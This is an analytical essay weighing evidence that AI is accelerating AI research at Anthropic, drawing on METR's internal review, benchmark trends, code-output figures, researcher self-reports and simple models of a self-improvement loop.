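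A single straight line best fitted the fourth measure, which came from WeirdML, a benchmark of small, unusual machine-learning problems. This is awkward for the view that AI will take over AI research, since these problems resemble that research more than school mathematics does. However, WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and companies may not have trained their models for such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of results from before the reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

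The capabilities of publicly released AI models have grown at a nearly steady rate since 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the leading models gained about 14 points a year on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from September 2024 to September 2026. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 thirteen months later, a gain of about 16 points a year, which is slightly faster than the overall rate but far from double it.

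Time horizons are no clearer as evidence. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 3 could do tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could do tasks of an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 could do tasks of twelve hours a year after that. Task length grew by a factor of about 22 in the first year and 8 in the second. If AI had been speeding up its own development throughout, one would expect the second increase to be larger. But three models are too few to prove much, and the first increase includes the switch to reasoning models.

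The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the faster growth of time horizons since 2024 will end in 2026 or 2027, because companies cannot keep increasing their spending on reinforcement learning at the recent rate. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. A company that uses 1 per cent of its training compute for this can increase the amount tenfold only twice before it uses its whole budget. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the budget does.

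### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR has since studied much better data than the public has. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff examined internal records at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and they published their conclusions on 5 November. The evidence available to METR included test scores of unreleased models, records of training compute and staff numbers, measures of how efficient Anthropic's methods had become, and about 15 interviews, according to a METR summary quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

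METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Taking other evidence into account, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

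The confidence interval covers only part of the uncertainty. The estimate varies even more with the choice of method, as Thomas points out in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*. It is also lower when METR pools the models of all AI developers, as one would expect if Anthropic had started slowly or had recently pulled ahead of its rivals. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR acknowledges that the pace from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low. A slow start would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is.

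METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If Anthropic is now improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, AI contributes about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. Without AI, the pace would be about 1.2 times the old one, and AI raises that pace by about 60 per cent. METR calls its attribution very uncertain and thinks that other causes were important in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

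METR also saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress in the next twelve months. This goes against the sceptics' argument that a shortage of experiments would soon hold research back. But METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, and it is not confident in its current view.

Outsiders can check very little of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts by saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). That may be true, but because of the cuts, the public has only METR's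 word for the most important part of the argument.

METR's finding deserves more trust than a company's report of its own success because it surprised METR's own staff. According to Mowshowitz, they had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. However, NDTV reports that METR's researchers disagreed about the evidence.

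### Tests, spending and usefulness

A sceptic can accept the figure of 1.9 and still doubt that Anthropic's models are becoming useful twice as fast. The index consists of tasks that a machine can mark, and companies train their models on such tasks. If agents are best at improving a number, as Nathan Lambert argues, a company that hands them more of its research should expect its test scores to rise faster than the quality of its models. Automated research, the process METR wanted to measure, could therefore distort the measurement further. METR acknowledges that the index may exaggerate progress for a similar reason and limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks.

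The index can also be too low. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes an internal model that scored only 1.5 points higher than Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models from earlier in the year. That gap is about a month's progress, but the internal model did much better than its predecessors on a test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's researchers. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic put little effort into the model's general skills because only its own staff would use it. If he is right, the index understates the kind of progress that matters most for a takeoff.

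More spending could also explain the speed-up, but METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, which rules out the most obvious version of that explanation. The steady growth of compute also makes the result more remarkable. Suppose half of Anthropic's earlier progress came from using more compute and half from better methods and data. If the compute half continues at its old pace, the other half must go 2.8 times as fast for overall progress to go 1.9 times as fast (0.5 + 1.4 = 1.9).

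But Anthropic's quarterly sales grew about twelvefold in a year, so besides compute it could afford far more researchers and training data than before. METR had figures for staff numbers and presumably allowed for them when it gave AI 80 per cent of the credit, but nobody outside the two organisations can repeat that calculation.

### The companies' own measurements

Naam's essay relies on a different set of internal records, OpenAI's published figures on how often its models completed real research tasks without human help. The models succeeded 86 per cent of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Over the first seven months of 2026, they succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks of roughly 15 minutes, and July was no better than the average. Naam would have expected OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to manage tasks of about four hours on METR's tests, 16 times as long, based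 on its ECI score. He concludes that real AI research is at least ten times harder for AI than the benchmarks imply.

Naam grants that the two sets of tasks are different. METR's tasks come with complete instructions, while a researcher's request may be vague. A researcher may also step in because that is quicker than waiting for the model to correct itself. The lack of improvement is even harder to interpret, because researchers tend to give better models harder work. If they assigned only trivial 15-minute tasks in January and subtle 15-minute tasks in July, the success rate could stay the same while the models became much more useful. Naam's figures are good evidence that AI could not yet do research unaided, but weak evidence that it had stopped getting better at research.

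They are also compatible with METR's finding. People at Anthropic told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them, and only slightly through work it does on its own.

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* explains Anthropic's own measure, the R&D Automation Index. The index runs from AL0, where AI takes no part, to AL5, where AI works fully autonomously. At AL4, AI can do most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise it. The share of Anthropic's AI research at that level rose from below 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. AI at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work, and it did not reach AL5 in any area.

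If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest as slowly as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). To double the pace, AI would also have to make the other 74 per cent go about one and a half times as fast. That is plausible, but the index is not enough to confirm it, because a task at AL4 can still take a long time to supervise. Anthropic also used its own models to rate the work, which it acknowledges is risky.

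Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of the index, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. The curve is steep, but researchers presumably hand over the easiest work first, so the last quarter of the work may take much longer to hand over than the first.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, the company still found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. According to Mowshowitz, the model's system card, a document about its abilities and risks, put the speed-up at a factor of 1.5 or more. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7. METR's estimate of 1.9 is higher because it includes newer internal models, Infobae reports. All three figures lie within METR's confidence interval, so the change from "no doubling" in September to "about twice as fast" in November reflects a fairly small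 change in the evidence.

### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR used this increase to estimate the effect on research. If a line of code is still as good and as concise as it used to be, every standard economic model he tried implies that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's total output (Kwa, 2026).

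One such model estimates the increase in research output by raising the increase in code to the power of coding's share of the work. If coding is 40 per cent of research, eight times as much code gives 8^0.4, or about 2.3 times as much research. But if agents write twice as many lines as a person would for the same purpose, the real increase is only fourfold, which gives 4^0.4, or about 1.7 times as much research. The result therefore depends on the assumed quality of the code, and people who use coding agents often complain that the agents write too much. Kwa presents the analysis as his own opinion and says that others at METR disagree.

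Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that software releases increased less than coding did, which also suggests a lower figure. If research at Anthropic increased as little with extra code as those releases did, eight times as much code would yield about 1.7 times as much research.

Researchers' own estimates are much higher. Todd reports that Anthropic's staff thought they were twice as productive with Claude Opus 4.6 and four times as productive with the first Mythos model. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October they put the gain from the best internal model at about twelvefold, double their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The latest figures come largely from informal polls on Slack, which METR considers very weak evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, its coarse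 questions and the way Anthropic framed them.

METR has good reason for its suspicion. In early 2025 it ran a randomised trial in which sixteen experienced programmers carried out 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. They took 19 per cent longer when they were allowed to use AI, but afterwards believed that it had cut their time by 20 per cent. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints the trial's abstract.

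AI tools have improved enormously since this trial, so it is now a poor guide to what they can do, but it still gives good reason to be wary of self-reports. However, these programmers overestimated their speed by only about half. An error of the same size would reduce Anthropic's factor of twelve to about eight, still far more than the rise in its pace of progress.

METR later repeated the experiment, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) gives data that suggest a speed-up. But the result is unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Suppose AI halves the time for five of a programmer's ten tasks and makes no difference to the other five. If she keeps the first five out of the trial because she might have to do them without AI, the trial will show no speed-up. The true gain is probably larger than the measured one, but nobody can tell by how much.

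If Anthropic's researchers really were twelve times as productive, sceptics would have a new argument, because a twelvefold increase in research labour would have only doubled the pace of progress. The pace would then rise with labour to the power of about 0.28, not far above 0.2, one of the low values in Naam's comparison of diminishing returns. Either the staff greatly exaggerate their productivity, or extra labour adds surprisingly little to progress. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the twelvefold gain is recent and may not show in the test scores yet.

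### Research without an answer key

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could handle research from beginning to end. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers, so the models could not have seen the answers in their training data. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

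Two projects are a very small sample, and authors may judge an approach too harshly when it differs from their own. But the result fits what people at Anthropic told METR. By the summer of 2026, agents could do most of the labour of a research project, but people still had to decide which results were worth having.

How much this limits self-improvement depends on how often AI research needs such judgement. In his 24 November answers to critics, Patel responds to Cindy Wu's objection that most of the work of building general AI lies in defining the right measure. She argues that someone has to turn a vague aim into a score that a model can raise without cheating, which takes data and well-designed tasks. Patel replies that AI research already has good measures, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematical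 problems it solves, and whether a model trained only on texts written before 1700 could work out general relativity.

The first of these is an excellent target for an automated researcher, because it is objective and quick to compute. The last is nearly useless, because almost every model would fail completely and a researcher could not tell whether a change had brought a model closer to success. Patel also points out that methods spread beyond the tasks they were invented for. Researchers developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and the same methods now help in many other fields. This answers Wu's objection better than Patel's list of measures does, because a company does not need a perfect measure if progress on an imperfect one usually carries over to other tasks.

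Wu also says Patel gives too little attention to data. Patel funded a study of this question and carried it out with Jerry Han, a Princeton student. They compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in the main stage of training than better designs did. The data improved mainly because researchers got better at filtering text and at using models to generate new text. Both tasks require expertise only in machine learning, so an automated AI researcher should be able to do them.

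This is a good reply to Reed's claim that a laboratory of AI researchers would run out of useful data, but only for the main stage of training. Later stages use problems and worked solutions that companies buy from lawyers, doctors and engineers, and public datasets do not contain these.

### A jump, a faster pace or a rising one

METR's figure is an average over a single year, and very different histories can produce the same average. In each of the following examples, a company makes two years' worth of progress, at the old pace, in the year to October 2026:

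| What happened in that year | Progress in the following year, at the old pace |
|---|---|
| One sudden jump worth a year of progress, with the old pace before and after it | 1 year's worth |
| The pace doubled at the start and stayed there | 2 years' worth |
| The pace rose steadily from the old level to three times that level, and keeps rising | 4 years' worth |

Anthropic's public models are compatible with the first row. Mowshowitz never believed this reading, but he accepts that the public models could be read as showing a single jump with the Mythos models and otherwise no change of pace. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express, and including them makes a one-time jump much harder to defend. Three models from four months are limited evidence, however, and one strong or weak successor could change the estimate again.

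METR warns that it may have given too little weight to evidence for the third row, namely that some growth rates had recently risen further. A gradual bend in a curve can also depend on the scale of the index, which matters when distinguishing the second row from the third.

Even a rising pace would not prove that the loop sustains itself, because Anthropic has also been adding people and chips. A loop too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress a great deal. Suppose its strength is 0.5, where 1 is the threshold for sustaining itself. Each advance that people make then leads, through better AI, to further progress half as large, which leads to progress a quarter as large, and so on. Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... adds up to 2, the pace would eventually be double what it would be without the loop. At 0.6, the value that follows from the fourfold gain Anthropic's staff reported earlier,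 it would be 2.5 times as fast, and at 0.9 ten times.

Naam can therefore accept METR's result and still maintain that the loop is too weak, but his own estimate is harder to defend. If the loop needs to be five to ten times stronger, as he estimates, its present strength is between 0.1 and 0.2, and it would raise the pace by only 11 to 25 per cent. METR's central figures imply about 60 per cent. To defend his estimate, Naam would have to argue that METR gives AI too much of the credit or that the index exaggerates the acceleration. Most of the evidence that could settle either point is in the part of the report that Anthropic removed.

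McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. Public models will provide a more independent test. If the leading ECI score rises 1.9 times as fast as it has since 2024, it will gain about 27 points a year instead of 14. By autumn 2027 it will be about 13 points above the earlier trend, a gap large enough for anyone to see without access to a company's records.
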